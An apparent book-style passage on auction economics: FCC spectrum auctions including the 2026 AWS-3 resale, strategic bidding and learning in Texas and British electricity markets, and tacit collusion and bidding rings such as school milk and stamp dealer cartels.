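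Owners of several stations had a reason to withhold some, which is the seller's version of demand reduction. Suppose the FCC must buy two of three stations and opens at a price of 20 for each. One owner has two stations, worth 1 and 2 to it if they stay on the air, and a rival's station is worth 9. If the owner offers both, the price falls to 9, the rival leaves and the owner receives 18. If it withholds the station worth 2, the FCC has to buy the other two at the opening price. The owner has 20 in cash and a station worth 2, and the FCC pays 40 instead of 18.

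Private equity firms bought many stations before the auction. Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues estimated in 2017 that owners of several stations could raise the FCC's buying costs by 22% by withholding some of them. They simulated the auction instead of analysing the bids, so the estimate is better evidence of what owners could gain than of what they did.

### Bidders who don't pay

A bidder who offers billions of dollars may be unable or unwilling to pay. In 1996 the FCC auctioned the "C block", a group of licences reserved for small companies, which could pay in instalments. Bids reached about $10 billion, and McMillan reports that all the major winners defaulted. The largest, NextWave, went bankrupt in 1998. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the FCC couldn't simply take the licences back, so much of the spectrum lay idle for years.

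Letting winning bidders pay in instalments rewards speculation. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A bidder who has to pay in full should bid at most 50. If it pays 10% now and can default on the rest, a winning bid of b costs 0.1b for certain and another 0.9b only if the licence proves valuable. Its expected profit is 50 − 0.55b, so it can bid up to about 91. McMillan says the designers foresaw the defaults, but politics forced the FCC to allow instalments.

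The FCC also helped some firms, particularly minority-owned ones, by giving them a discount on their winning bids, and theory supports this much better. If a strong company values a licence at 10 and a weak one values it at 6, the price in a rising auction stops at 6. With a 25% discount, the weak company can bid up to 8, because it would pay only 6, so the strong company has to pay 8 to win. A moderate discount can therefore raise revenue even if the favoured company never wins.

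Bidders defaulted again after the FCC's 2014 auction of the AWS-3 band, which raised more than $40 billion. Two companies backed by the satellite broadcaster DISH had claimed small-business discounts worth about $3.3 billion. When the FCC refused the discounts, the companies defaulted on bids of about that amount.

A defaulting bidder has to cover any shortfall when the FCC resells the licence, plus a percentage of its bid or the new price, whichever is lower. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) puts that percentage at 20% for bidders who default in the resale. At that rate, a company that defaults on a bid of 100 would owe 40 + 12 = 52 if the licence later sold for 60, and 20 if it sold for 130. The penalty makes speculation expensive but doesn't put the spectrum to use. Telecompaper's *FCC starts auction of 200 5G-grade spectrum licences* reports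 that the licences had been inactive for more than ten years when the FCC offered them again.

### The June 2026 resale

The resale ran from June 2 to June 23, 2026. According to the FCC's *Auction 113* results page, 17 bidders qualified, seven won, and all 200 licences sold for $3.57 billion after 72 rounds.

The FCC used a format it calls "clock-1", and the Federal Register (2025) sets out its reasons. The system announces a price for each licence, and bidders say only whether they want it at that price. If more than one does, the price rises. The auction ends when no licence has more than one taker. Because bidders don't choose their own amounts, they have less room to signal to each other. The FCC sold each licence separately because the 200 licences covered 199 markets, leaving hardly any identical blocks to group.

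The FCC still uses the 1994 rules in an altered form. Every licence stays open until the end. Bidders had to be active on 95% of their eligibility, and when one commenter asked for 90% to help small companies, the FCC replied that a lower requirement would let bidders delay and make early prices less informative. It also refused to let bidders skip a round without losing eligibility, because the auctioneer in a clock auction must know exactly when demand falls to one bidder.

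The exposure problem also remains. If a bidder asks to drop a licence that nobody else wants at that price, the system rejects the request, so the last bidder is as committed as the holder of a standing bid was in 1994.

Three commenters wanted a reserve price for the sale as a whole, and one suggested $3.3 billion, the sum of the defaulted bids. A reserve would have protected the defaulters from large shortfall payments. The FCC declined, arguing that minimum opening bids already worked as reserves and that the sale would raise nothing if bids fell short of the total. Bids passed $3.3 billion by about 8%, a thin margin given that missing such a reserve would have cancelled the whole sale. Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold* explains that EchoStar, which owns DISH, owes nothing more because bids also passed the $2.9 billion it needed.

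Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* reports that Verizon spent $3.16 billion on 82 licences, nearly nine tenths of total spending. T-Mobile won 102 licences for $278 million, and AT&T won ten for $121 million.

The FCC had used the same format in 2022 to sell licences in the 2.5 GHz band, where T-Mobile already held much of the spectrum. That auction raised only $427 million, and T-Mobile won 7,156 of the 7,872 licences sold, according to TelecomLead's *FCC concludes 2.5 GHz spectrum auction fetching $427 mn*. The licences differed too much to compare revenue directly, but the result fits Klemperer's point that rivals have little reason to compete against an obvious winner.

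### The upper C-band sale

The next sale is much larger. Neenan's *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (2026) reports that the FCC will start selling 160 megahertz in the upper C-band on April 27, 2027. The satellite companies and other current users estimate that moving them will cost $4.33 billion. The buyers will be responsible for the cost of clearing the band, so they should bid correspondingly less. Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction* says that the FCC adopted the final procedures in November 2026 and aims to finish by July 4, 2027, the deadline in the law.

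The FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-band* (July 2026) proposed a design for selling 3,248 licences, eight blocks in each of 406 areas. The current users must leave all eight blocks in an area by the same date, so the FCC proposed to treat the blocks as identical, which reduces the number of products from 3,248 to 406. Bidders say how many blocks they want in each area, and the price rises while they want more than eight in total. Every winner in an area pays the same price per block. In a second phase, winners can pay extra for particular frequencies, but each is certain to receive adjacent blocks whether or not it bids.

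A bidder that tries to switch between areas can still lose eligibility without getting the block it wants. Suppose it wants to give up two blocks in one area, worth 10 bidding units each, and take one block worth 20 units in another. If total demand in the first area exceeds supply by only one block, the system lets it drop only one. That frees 10 units, too few for the new block, and the bidder loses the eligibility tied to them. Some earlier auctions let companies bid beyond their eligibility to avoid this. The FCC was inclined to leave that option out, because few bidders had used it and it made bidding more complicated.

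Selling identical blocks at a single price also encourages demand reduction. Suppose three national carriers each want three of the eight blocks in an area, and each block is worth 10 to them. At a price of 6, a carrier that drops one block ends the bidding and gains 2 × 4 = 8. If it holds out and a rival drops a block at 8, it gains only 3 × 2 = 6. Holding out is better only if a rival drops a block before the price reaches about 7.33. Smaller companies that want a block or two make such an early end less likely, and high opening prices limit how much revenue the government can lose. The lower C-band auction of 2020 and 2021 also sold identical blocks by a rising clock, and it raised about $81 billion, more than any other US spectrum auction.

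## Electricity markets: do firms that bid every day reach the equilibrium?

A power company may bid to supply electricity every hour, against mostly the same rivals, whereas a government may sell a band of spectrum once in a decade. If practice brings bidders to equilibrium, we should see it in electricity markets. Researchers can also check this more directly than in most markets. A power plant's running cost depends mainly on the price of fuel and how efficiently the plant burns it, so researchers can calculate costs instead of inferring them from bids.

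### The best price for a seller

In a typical electricity auction, each company submits a list of quantities and the price it wants for each. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand. It then pays every accepted seller the price of the last offer it needed, which makes this a uniform-price auction.

Suppose customers need 2,000 units of electricity in a given hour, whatever the price, and one company's rivals offer 600 + 20p units in total at a price of p. The company faces what remains, its residual demand:

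1400 − 20p.

Each unit costs the company 30 to make. Many power companies sell most of their output months ahead at fixed prices. This one has already sold 400 units that way, so a higher auction price earns it nothing extra on them.

Now suppose the price is 40, so the company produces 600 units. If it pushes the price up by 1, it gains 1 on each of the 200 units it hasn't sold by contract. It also loses 20 units of sales, each of which made a profit of 10. The gain and the loss are both 200, so 40 is the best price. In general,

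markup over cost = uncontracted output ÷ slope of residual demand,

where the slope is the number of units the company loses when the price rises by 1.

| Units already sold by contract | Best price | Units produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 400 |
| 400 | 40 | 600 |
| 800 | 30 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 900 |

With no contracts, the company's most profitable price is 50. If it has already sold 800 units in advance by contract, it chooses a price of 30, the same as under full competition. If it has sold 1,000 units, it wants a price of 25, which is below its cost, because it can then buy 100 of the units it owes for 25 each instead of making them for 30.

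The company has to bid before it knows how hot the afternoon will be, but it doesn't need to forecast demand exactly. It can offer 400 units at $30 and another 20 units for each extra dollar. If higher demand raises the price to $50, the company produces 800 units, which is again its best choice. The same schedule is best at every level of demand as long as surprises change only the amount of residual demand, not how steeply it falls as the price rises. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) showed that such schedules can form an equilibrium even when companies don't know each other's contracts.

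A company that raises its offers to earn more on everything else it sells is doing the seller's version of demand reduction. Catherine Wolfram's *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction* found this in the daily auctions of England and Wales. According to a later paper on New York, *Strategic bidding in multi‐unit auctions with capacity constrained bidders*, she found that larger suppliers bid higher than smaller ones because they earn the higher price on more running plants. This shows that bids move in the direction the theory predicts, but not that firms bid as well as they could.

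### Texas: most companies left the money on the table

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market in 2001. Companies sold most of their power by contract and told the grid operator a day ahead how much they would produce. An hourly auction then raised or lowered production to match actual demand. The auction handled only 2% to 5% of the electricity, and a company could submit a bid schedule with up to 40 points.

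Hortaçsu and Puller compared actual offers with best responses for 35 companies in the 6 pm weekday auctions from September 2001 to January 2003. They knew which generators were running, how much fuel each one used and what the fuel cost. They didn't know the contracts, so they took each company's contracted quantity to be the quantity at which its offers crossed its costs. This assumes only that a company offers above cost when it is a net seller and below cost when it is a net buyer.

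They measured performance as a share of attainable profit. A company that offers nothing beyond its contracts scores zero, and one that plays a best response scores 100%. The numerical example illustrates the scores in between, again with 400 units under contract.

| Extra units offered per dollar above cost | Price | Extra units sold | Extra profit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
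| 5 | 46 | 80 | 1,280 | 64% |
| 20 (best response) | 40 | 200 | 2,000 | 100% |

The usual mistake in Texas was to offer too little electricity, which drives up the price but leaves the company with hardly anything to sell at that price.

| Company | Best-response sales (megawatts) | Attainable profit per hour | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 507 | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | 441 | $3,159 | 39% |
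| Calpine | 408 | $2,214 | 37% |
| Guadalupe | 396 | $2,380 | 6% |
| City of Bryan | 56 | $488 | 45% |

On one day that Hortaçsu and Puller illustrate, Guadalupe could produce more power from a running generator for $28, but it offered no extra power until the price reached $33. It would cut its output only if the price fell to $11, although at any price below $28 it could have bought the power it owed for less than it cost to make.

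The companies had the information to do better. The grid operator published the total of all offers two days later. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what each company would have earned by playing a best response to its rivals' offers from three days before. Companies would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour this way, compared with $1,204 if they had known that day's offers perfectly.

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency*, returned to the same market to explain the pattern. They studied 99 auctions from August 2002 to January 2003, after the companies had already bid in every hour of a full year. Only Reliant earned more than half of its attainable profit. (TXU owned more plants, but Reliant had the most to gain in this auction.)

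They considered several innocent explanations. If they had underestimated a company's costs, its offers would look too high overall, but the Texas offers were too steep, with prices too low on one side of the contracted quantity and too high on the other. Congested power lines don't explain the steep offers either, because companies on both sides of the bottlenecks made them. Collusion is implausible because many small companies sold almost nothing, so the large ones would have had to pay them to stay out.

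The steep offers were also wasteful, because the operator had to run expensive plants while cheaper ones stood partly idle. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that production in the hourly auction cost 27% more than necessary. About a fifth of the excess came from the six best performers using their market power, and the rest came from the other firms' steep offers. This split is approximate because the data were complete for only part of the period.

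Whether the companies improved depends on the measure. The 2019 study found that they offered essentially the same amount of power in the second year as in the first. The 2008 study found that profits improved by about 3 percentage points of the attainable profit every 100 days. The two results are compatible, and even the improvement in profits is slow. At that rate, a company that starts at 10% of its attainable profit needs about eight years to reach 100%.

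### A model of unequal skill

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model. A level-0 company offers only its contracted quantity. A level-1 company plays a best response to rivals it believes are all at level 0. A level-2 company believes its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Every company above level 0 optimizes, but it underestimates how strategic its rivals are.

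The model produces steep offers because a level-1 company assumes that its level-0 rivals sell no more when the price rises, so it expects to lose few sales by asking a higher price. If the company in the example believes that its residual demand falls by 5 units per dollar when it actually falls by 20, it will offer 5 extra units per dollar and earn 64% of its attainable profit. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more electricity at a given price.

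In the model, the probability of each level depends on a company's size. The smallest of the 12 companies had about a 50% chance of being at level 0, and the largest behaved much as equilibrium theory predicts. Companies whose trading staff had a degree in economics, business or finance also ranked at higher levels, although the researchers had to infer who ran the bidding from LinkedIn and similar sources.

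To test the model, they left out two months in autumn 2002 when a nuclear plant shut down unexpectedly, estimated the levels from the remaining auctions, and used them to predict profits during the shutdown. The hierarchy model explained 56% of the variation in profits, compared with 25% for the best-response model. A simpler comparison also supports the hierarchy model. The shutdown made residual demand steeper, and the three largest companies responded with steeper offers while the three smallest did not.

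The test favours the hierarchy model somewhat more than it appears to, because the researchers chose the level-0 behaviour after seeing that the weakest bidders in Texas behaved that way. They also inferred each company's contracts from the bids that both models are supposed to predict, which helps both models. Still, a company's size mattered a great deal to how close it came to a best response in Texas, and equilibrium theory does not explain why it should.

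### Britain: four years to settle

Britain's grid has to keep the frequency of its alternating current within 1% of 50 cycles per second. The frequency drifts whenever supply and demand differ, so the grid operator, National Grid, pays some generators to stand ready to adjust their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Until November 2005, generators had to provide it at a regulated price. After that, each generator named its own price once a month, and National Grid paid that price whenever it used the generator's service.

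National Grid had opposed the change, arguing that it had to buy the service whatever it cost and that generators would exploit this. The regulator dismissed the objection, and the price doubled within a year.

*Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows the market through its first six years. Demand and the set of generators changed little until the middle of 2009, so most of the price changes before then probably came from companies learning how to bid.

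At first they bid very differently. Barking, Peterhead and Seabank priced themselves out of the market, while others started low and gradually raised their prices. Drax, which had the largest share of the market, hired a trader specifically for frequency response in 2006 and more than tripled its revenue from that service within a year. Its steep price increases pushed the average price to a peak in early 2007. Seabank and Barking then cut their prices sharply and took business from Drax, which had to cut its own. Drax tried a higher price again at the end of 2007, but nobody followed, and it dropped the increase after two months.

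Doraszelski and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the bids. The first was a Nash equilibrium in which every company knows the others' costs and how National Grid responds to prices. The second was a learning model. In its simplest form, each company expects its rivals to repeat last month's bids and plays a best response, and it updates its estimate of how sensitive National Grid is to price as new data arrive. (A no-regret algorithm, by contrast, needs no forecast of the rivals' bids.)

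| Period | Average price (£ per megawatt-hour) | Error of the learning model | Error of the equilibrium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | from 3.1 up to 7.2 | not tested | not tested |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | down to 4.8 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | between 4.3 and 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

While prices were falling, the learning model's average error was about half that of the equilibrium model. It was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.31, when run for the whole period on its own earlier predictions. Once prices had settled, after three and a half to four years of monthly bids, the two models were about equally accurate. Neither was designed to cover the first phase, when companies were experimenting.

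The equilibrium model's good fit in the last period is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it seems. Nobody could observe what it costs a generator to provide frequency response, mostly in wear and tear, so the researchers estimated the costs by assuming that companies' bids in the last period were right on average. An equilibrium model with those costs is bound to fit that period fairly well. Still, the estimates look reasonable, at about £1.3 per megawatt-hour on average, and the learning model also moves towards the equilibrium, which learning models don't always do.

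The service was still expensive at equilibrium, at more than three times the estimated cost and about 50% above the price in the market's first month. National Grid's warning was right about the direction of prices, even after companies had learned to compete.

### Why did Britain settle when Texas didn't?

British companies' bids differed from the best ones by 8% to 24% on average, but the ten largest companies lost only between 0.5% and 8.2% of their profits as a result. RWE rarely changed its bids and lost about £770,000 over six years, which might not have been enough to pay a full-time employee to watch the market. The losses were small because the profit curve is flat near its top. In the numerical example, a company that sets the price at 42 instead of 40 loses 4% of its extra profit. The Texas companies at the bottom of the table were far from the top of the curve because they hardly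 took part.

The British figures may make the companies look closer to equilibrium than they were, because estimating costs from the companies' own bids hides any mistake they kept making throughout the last period. The Texas study is a stricter test because it uses costs calculated from fuel data.

The cost of good bidding explains part of the difference. One participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple trading desk in Texas would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone is $114 an hour, more than the smallest companies could have earned from the auction. But cost can't fully explain the difference for companies the size of Guadalupe, which was giving up more than $2,200 an hour at 6 pm. Even if a typical hour offered a tenth of that, a desk would have paid for itself within a few years.

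Attention probably matters more. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues interviewed some of the companies in 2004. The larger companies had trading floors, staff with PhDs and their own bidding software. At the smaller companies, the people responsible for bidding specialized in running the plant and did not seem to think in terms of residual demand. These companies made only a small part of their sales through the auction, and several said they had no resources to check afterwards how well they had bid.

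The British task was also easier. A company chose one price a month for each generator, and National Grid published every rival's bid and sales. In Texas a company chose a whole schedule for every hour and had to adapt it to its contracts. The three-day rule shows that the published data were good enough to support an excellent strategy, but a company still had to turn them into a schedule.

The studies also cover different lengths of time. The Texas data end after 17 months. If the British study had ended at that point, just after the price peaked, it would have found companies far from equilibrium, so Texas may have settled later. But the Texas companies had bid in thousands of auctions in those 17 months, while the British companies needed only about 42 rounds to settle. The number of repetitions seems to matter less than whether someone has the time and incentive to look at the results.

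Competition did not quickly drive out the poor bidders either. By 2005, only one of the 12 Texas companies in the 2019 study had changed owners.

### Reserves and batteries

The newest evidence concerns operating reserves, capacity that stands ready in case a plant fails or demand jumps. *An empirical analysis of supply offers in the ERCOT operating reserves markets* examines what owners of this capacity offered to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Reserves became more expensive on summer afternoons, as theory predicts, because capacity held in reserve can't sell energy when energy is most valuable. Standard computer models of electricity markets don't capture this because they treat reserve offers as constant over time.

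Offers also differed greatly between owners, as they had two decades earlier, but this doesn't show that some owners bid badly. Batteries, for example, offered reserves at very low prices, which may well be sensible because they burn no fuel while they wait. To measure mistakes, researchers would need to know each owner's costs, which are becoming harder to calculate. A battery's main cost of selling power now is losing the chance to sell it later, and estimating that cost requires a forecast of later prices. Batteries supplied about 1% of Texas power in 2025 but set the price 23% of the time, according to Energy Risk's *Ercot reforms ace winter but Iran conflict and summer pose bigger test*.

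The rules have changed since that study. On December 5, 2025, ERCOT began to clear energy and reserves together in real time (Drake (2026), *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*, gives the operator's account). Before that, it bought reserves only a day ahead. Canary Media's *Texas’ energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo* reports that Eolian, a large battery owner, responded by withdrawing its fleet from the day-ahead reserve auctions because it couldn't predict how ERCOT would use its batteries. ESS News' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that, outside the storm, energy and reserves were cheaper in the first months after the change than in the 60 days before it. These early results may mislead, as the early months did in Britain.

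### How regulators use residual demand

A regulator can use the markup formula to find ways to make a seller want a lower price, such as forward contracts. In the example, a company that has sold 400 units in advance prefers a price of 40 to one of 50, even with no limit on what it may charge. The contracts have to come first, because a company that expects to set a high price tomorrow will also ask a high price for a contract today.

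Regulators also look for companies whose output is needed to meet demand. Suppose customers need 1,000 units, one company can produce 300, and its rivals can produce only 900 in total. The operator must buy at least 100 units from that company, at whatever price it asks up to the legal maximum. If each unit costs the company 30 to produce, the usual price is 50 and the maximum is 1,000, it can offer all 300 units at 50 and make a profit of 20 × 300 = 6,000, or ask for 1,000, sell only 100 units and make 970 × 100 = 97,000.

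Economists call such a company a pivotal supplier. A company can be pivotal on a hot afternoon with a modest market share, so a regulator who looks only at market shares will miss it. Contracts also affect the incentive to ask for the maximum. If the company had already sold 200 units under contract, asking for the maximum would leave it 100 units short, which it would have to buy at 1,000.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, checks for this when a congested line leaves an area with few sellers. It tests whether the area could meet its demand without the company and its two largest rivals. If not, PJM can replace the company's offer with one based on cost. In Texas, an independent monitor, Potomac Economics, reviews the market every year. Its *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025) covers which suppliers could raise prices, how suppliers behaved and what limits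 they have accepted.

California's market lacked these protections. After it opened in 1998, the state's large utilities sold many of their power plants and bought most of their electricity at daily prices, with few long-term contracts. In 2000 a dry year, high gas prices and strong demand left little spare capacity. Spending on wholesale power rose from about $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to about $9 billion in the summer of 2000. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated in 2002 that market power accounted for 59% of the increase, and higher costs and ordinary scarcity for the rest. Hortaçsu and Puller cite the same researchers' finding that production in 2000 cost 14% more than it would have under competition. This added production cost was modest compared with the extra payments, because a higher price applies to every unit sold, including those from plants whose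 operation did not change.

Blackouts followed in early 2001, and one of the largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric, went bankrupt in April. The state then signed long-term contracts, federal regulators capped prices across the western states, and prices fell that summer. Gas had also become cheaper and customers were saving power, so it is unclear how much the contracts contributed. Because the state signed them at the height of the crisis, its customers paid high prices for years.

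In Texas, companies that bid poorly caused most of the measured waste, which suggests a different job for regulators. Market monitors usually look for companies that are too good at raising prices. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues calculated that raising the least skilled companies to the middle level would improve efficiency by 9% to 16%. In their simulations, waste also fell when a large company merged with a small one and took over its bidding, although this left fewer competitors. When a large company took over a medium-sized one, the loss of competition outweighed the gain in skill.

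### One price for all, or each seller's own bid?

Critics of uniform pricing often object that it overpays cheap plants. Suppose a wind farm can produce 100 units at no cost, a coal plant 100 units at 40 each, and a gas plant 100 units at 100 each. Customers need 250 units. If every plant bids its cost, the gas plant sets a price of 100 for every unit, and customers pay 25,000. If the operator instead paid each plant its own bid, the same bids would cost customers only 9,000.

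But sellers would change their bids. A wind farm that bids zero would now earn nothing, so its owner would try to guess the gas plant's bid and ask for slightly less. If everyone guesses well, customers again pay close to 25,000. In 2000 California's power exchange asked a panel of economists led by Alfred Kahn whether it should switch to paying sellers their bids, and the panel advised against it for this reason.

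Guessing also causes waste. Suppose the wind farm bids 95 and the coal plant 90, and customers need only 100 units. The operator then buys from the coal plant, which spends 40 to produce each unit, while the wind farm stands idle. Under uniform pricing, a company too small to move the price can simply bid its cost, much like a bidder in a second-price auction. That strategy stops working when each seller is paid its own bid, and the Texas results suggest that small companies would be the worst at finding another.

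Under uniform pricing, a company with many plants can raise the bid of one plant and earn more on all the others. The argument for paying each plant only its own bid is that it removes this reward. In a 2006 model of competing generators by Natalia Fabra, Nils-Henrik von der Fehr and David Harbord, average prices were lower when sellers received their own bids, but neither rule was always better at getting the cheapest plants to run.

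Field evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In 2001 Britain replaced its uniform-price pool with private contracts and a small balancing market that pays sellers their bids. Prices fell around that time, but the dominant generators had also sold many of their plants. The frequency-response market paid each generator its bid from the start, and the price still doubled within a year. Paying sellers their bids therefore doesn't guarantee low prices, although nobody knows how a uniform price would have worked in that market.

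The argument returned to Europe in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries. Gas plants often set the price of electricity, so wind, solar and nuclear plants earned far more than usual although their costs had hardly changed. Several politicians called for an end to uniform pricing. The European Union temporarily limited the revenue of such plants to €180 per megawatt-hour, and Spain and Portugal subsidized gas for power stations to lower the price of electricity for everyone.

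The EU's 2024 reform kept the uniform price but requires new wind, solar and nuclear plants that receive certain kinds of public support to accept contracts that fix their revenue per unit. With a fixed price of 60, a plant pays back 40 per unit when the market price is 100 and receives an extra 30 when the market price is 30. Customers get most of the benefit they might have hoped to get from paying each seller its bid, and sellers don't have to guess each other's bids. The contracts also work like selling output in advance, so a company that owns both wind farms and gas plants gains less from raising the market price. Older plants without such contracts still earn the price that gas plants set.

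## Collusion among bidders who meet again and again

Bidders who often face each other can learn not to compete. Economists call this tacit collusion when the bidders have made no explicit agreement. Antitrust law mainly punishes agreements, so tacit collusion is often legal, while bidders who agree to fix their bids commit a crime in many countries.

### What the folk theorem allows

Suppose two bidders each value an item at 100, both know this, and a seller offers one such item every week in a first-price auction. In a single auction, each would bid about 100 and earn almost nothing. Now suppose both bid 10 every week and a coin toss settles the tie, so each earns 45 a week on average. Either could bid a cent more, win for certain and earn almost 90 that week, but from then on both would bid 100 and earn nothing.

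Whether cheating is profitable depends on how much the bidders care about later auctions. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a bidder gives to a profit in the next auction relative to the same profit today. It is below 1 because later money is worth less and the bidders may not meet again. Earning 45 in this auction and every later one is worth 45/(1 − δ), which is at least 90 if δ is at least 1/2.

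This threshold does not depend on the price being 10. At a price of 70, each bidder earns 15 a week and a cheat earns 30 once, so δ must again be at least 1/2. If the bidders are that patient, every price from 0 to 100, including the competitive one, can be an equilibrium price.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. Take any average profits that some pattern of play could produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. If the game has no known end, and the players are patient enough and can see what the others did, some Nash equilibrium yields those profits. (A known last auction can spoil this. Nobody could punish cheating in it, so everyone would compete there, which removes the threat from the auction before it, and so on back to the first.)

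The theorem alone can't predict the price, because any price between 0 and 100 in the example is consistent with it. A forecast also needs an assumption about which equilibrium the bidders find. The theorem is more useful for comparing markets. If n bidders share the wins equally, for instance, collusion requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 with ten bidders, so it should be harder with more bidders.

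### Taking turns

Bidders can also take turns winning. With two bidders, A wins the odd-numbered auctions by bidding a cent while B bids nothing, and they swap roles in the even-numbered ones.

When it isn't B's turn, B can bid two cents and gain nearly 100 at once, but then A competes forever and B earns nothing more. If B waits, it earns 100 in the next auction and in every second one after that, which is worth

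100 × (δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + ...) = 100 × δ/(1 − δ²).

Waiting is at least as good as cheating if this is 100 or more, which means

δ + δ² ≥ 1,

so δ has to be about 0.62 or higher. With δ = 0.7, waiting is worth 137. With δ = 0.5, it is worth only 67. The threshold is higher than for splitting ties because the bidder who waits gives up a certain win instead of half of one. It rises to 0.86 with five bidders and 0.93 with ten, because each has to wait longer for a turn.

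Under second-price rules, A can bid its full value of 100 when it is A's turn. B still bids nothing, so A pays nothing. To take the item, B would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 100. B gains nothing by doing this, so the bidders don't need a threat to prevent it. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, work out both cases and find that the second-price threshold falls to zero as the steps between possible bids shrink.

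The same reasoning applies to larger rings. Cornerstone Research's *Bid Rigging and Umbrella Damages* (2023) explains that a ring in a second-price auction doesn't need most of its members to change how they bid. The designated winner bids as usual, and the others avoid raising the price. In a first-price auction, the designated winner has to bid low to profit, and another member can easily beat a low bid.

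Rotation is harder to sustain when values vary. Suppose each bidder's value is drawn anew for every auction, uniformly between 0 and 1. A bidder whose value is 1 when it is the other's turn gives up twice what an average turn brings by staying out, and would still earn 1/6 per auction if cheating led to a return to competition. The first-price threshold therefore rises from 0.62 to about 0.91. Rotation also wastes value, because half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Two bidders who take turns earn 1/2 per auction between them, which is more than the 1/3 they earn by competing but less than the 2/3 they would earn if the one with the higher value always won. Real rings have therefore worked hard at deciding who should win.

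### Milk for schools

School boards in the United States buy milk through sealed bids, and the dairy with the lowest bid wins. Dairies rigged these auctions in many states. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examines contracts from the 1980s in Florida, where ten firms pleaded guilty, and around Dallas and Fort Worth, where seven did.

The school milk market was very well suited to a ring. The contract fixed everything except the price. Three firms won more than half of the business in each state, and schools bought about the same amount of milk whatever the price. The school boards read out every bid and bidder's name on the day of the auction, so the ring saw at once if a member had cheated. The boards held their auctions on different dates from April to July, with 239 contracts a year in the Florida data and 136 in the Texas data, so the ring could punish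 a cheat within weeks. In the formula, δ from one contract to the next was therefore close to 1.

The two rings shared the gains differently. According to an indictment, Florida dairies paid others to submit bids meant to lose. Market shares there changed a lot from year to year, and ring members kept only 35% of the contracts they had won the year before. Investigators found no such payments in Texas, where the previous winner kept 79% of contracts. When a Texas dairy lost one district to another member, it typically gained a different one.

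A bidding ring without side payments has to give every member a steady share of the contracts, even in a year when one of them has higher costs, so it should be less profitable than a ring with them. Pesendorfer proved that this disadvantage nearly disappears when there are many contracts. Each member can rank the contracts by how much it wants them, and each contract goes to whoever ranks it highest. With over a hundred contracts a year, this is almost as profitable as using side payments, and it leaves no payments for an investigator to find.

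According to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015), dairies colluding on school milk contracts did not compete for a district that another member had won the year before, and they submitted deliberately high bids so that the intended firm would win. The state sued 13 dairies on behalf of 451 school districts and settled before trial. Porter and Zona (1999), in *Ohio School Milk Markets*, compared Cincinnati dairies with a control group and estimated that collusion raised prices by about 6.5%, roughly the cost of trucking the milk 50 miles. Gabrielli and Willington (2020), in *Assessment of Collusion Damages in First Price Auctions*, estimated about 7% from the same data with a method that needs no control group.

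Those overcharges are small beside the near-total gains in the rotation example, partly because the rings didn't include every dairy. Outside dairies could still bid, which limited how much the rings could ask. Outsiders also gain from a ring, since they can charge more when their main rivals do. Cornerstone Research cites an estimate that in Texas, the damage on contracts won by outsiders was 35% to 100% of the damage on contracts won by the ring. More generally, Connor and Werner (2019) put the median overcharge of bidding rings about 25% below that of ordinary price-fixing cartels.

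The penalties may not have been large enough to deter collusion. Florida school boards awarded about $200 million in contracts from 1980 to 1989, and they overpaid by about $12 million if the overcharge was like Ohio's. The ten firms paid about $15 million in criminal fines. But according to the indictments, the scheme began in the late 1960s, so the $12 million leaves out any earlier overcharges. A dairy deciding whether to join would also have counted on a fair chance of never being caught.

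### Stamps, and a taxi driver

From around 1980 until 1997, a ring of stamp dealers operated in New York's auction houses, which sell by rising bids. For *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker (2010) obtained a full year of the ring's records, covering more than 1,700 internal auctions.

Before each sale, the 11 members sent sealed bids for the lots they wanted to an agent, a taxi and limousine driver whom they paid $30 an hour. The highest bidder in this "knockout" won the right to the lot, and the agent bid for it at the real auction up to the amount of the knockout bid. The winner then compensated the others. One lot, which the ring bought for $6,750 in June 1997, worked out like this:

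| Dealer | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

The gap between the auction price and B's bid was $750. A kept half, and B and G split the rest. The gap between B's bid and G's was $500, which A and G split equally. J had bid less than the price, so the ring hadn't saved J anything.

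These payments rewarded dealers for exaggerating. If B had bid $7,900, it would have received $287.50. Weaker dealers could bid more than a lot was worth to them and hope to lose. But the highest knockout bid was also the ring's limit in the real auction, so inflated bids sometimes made the ring pay too much.

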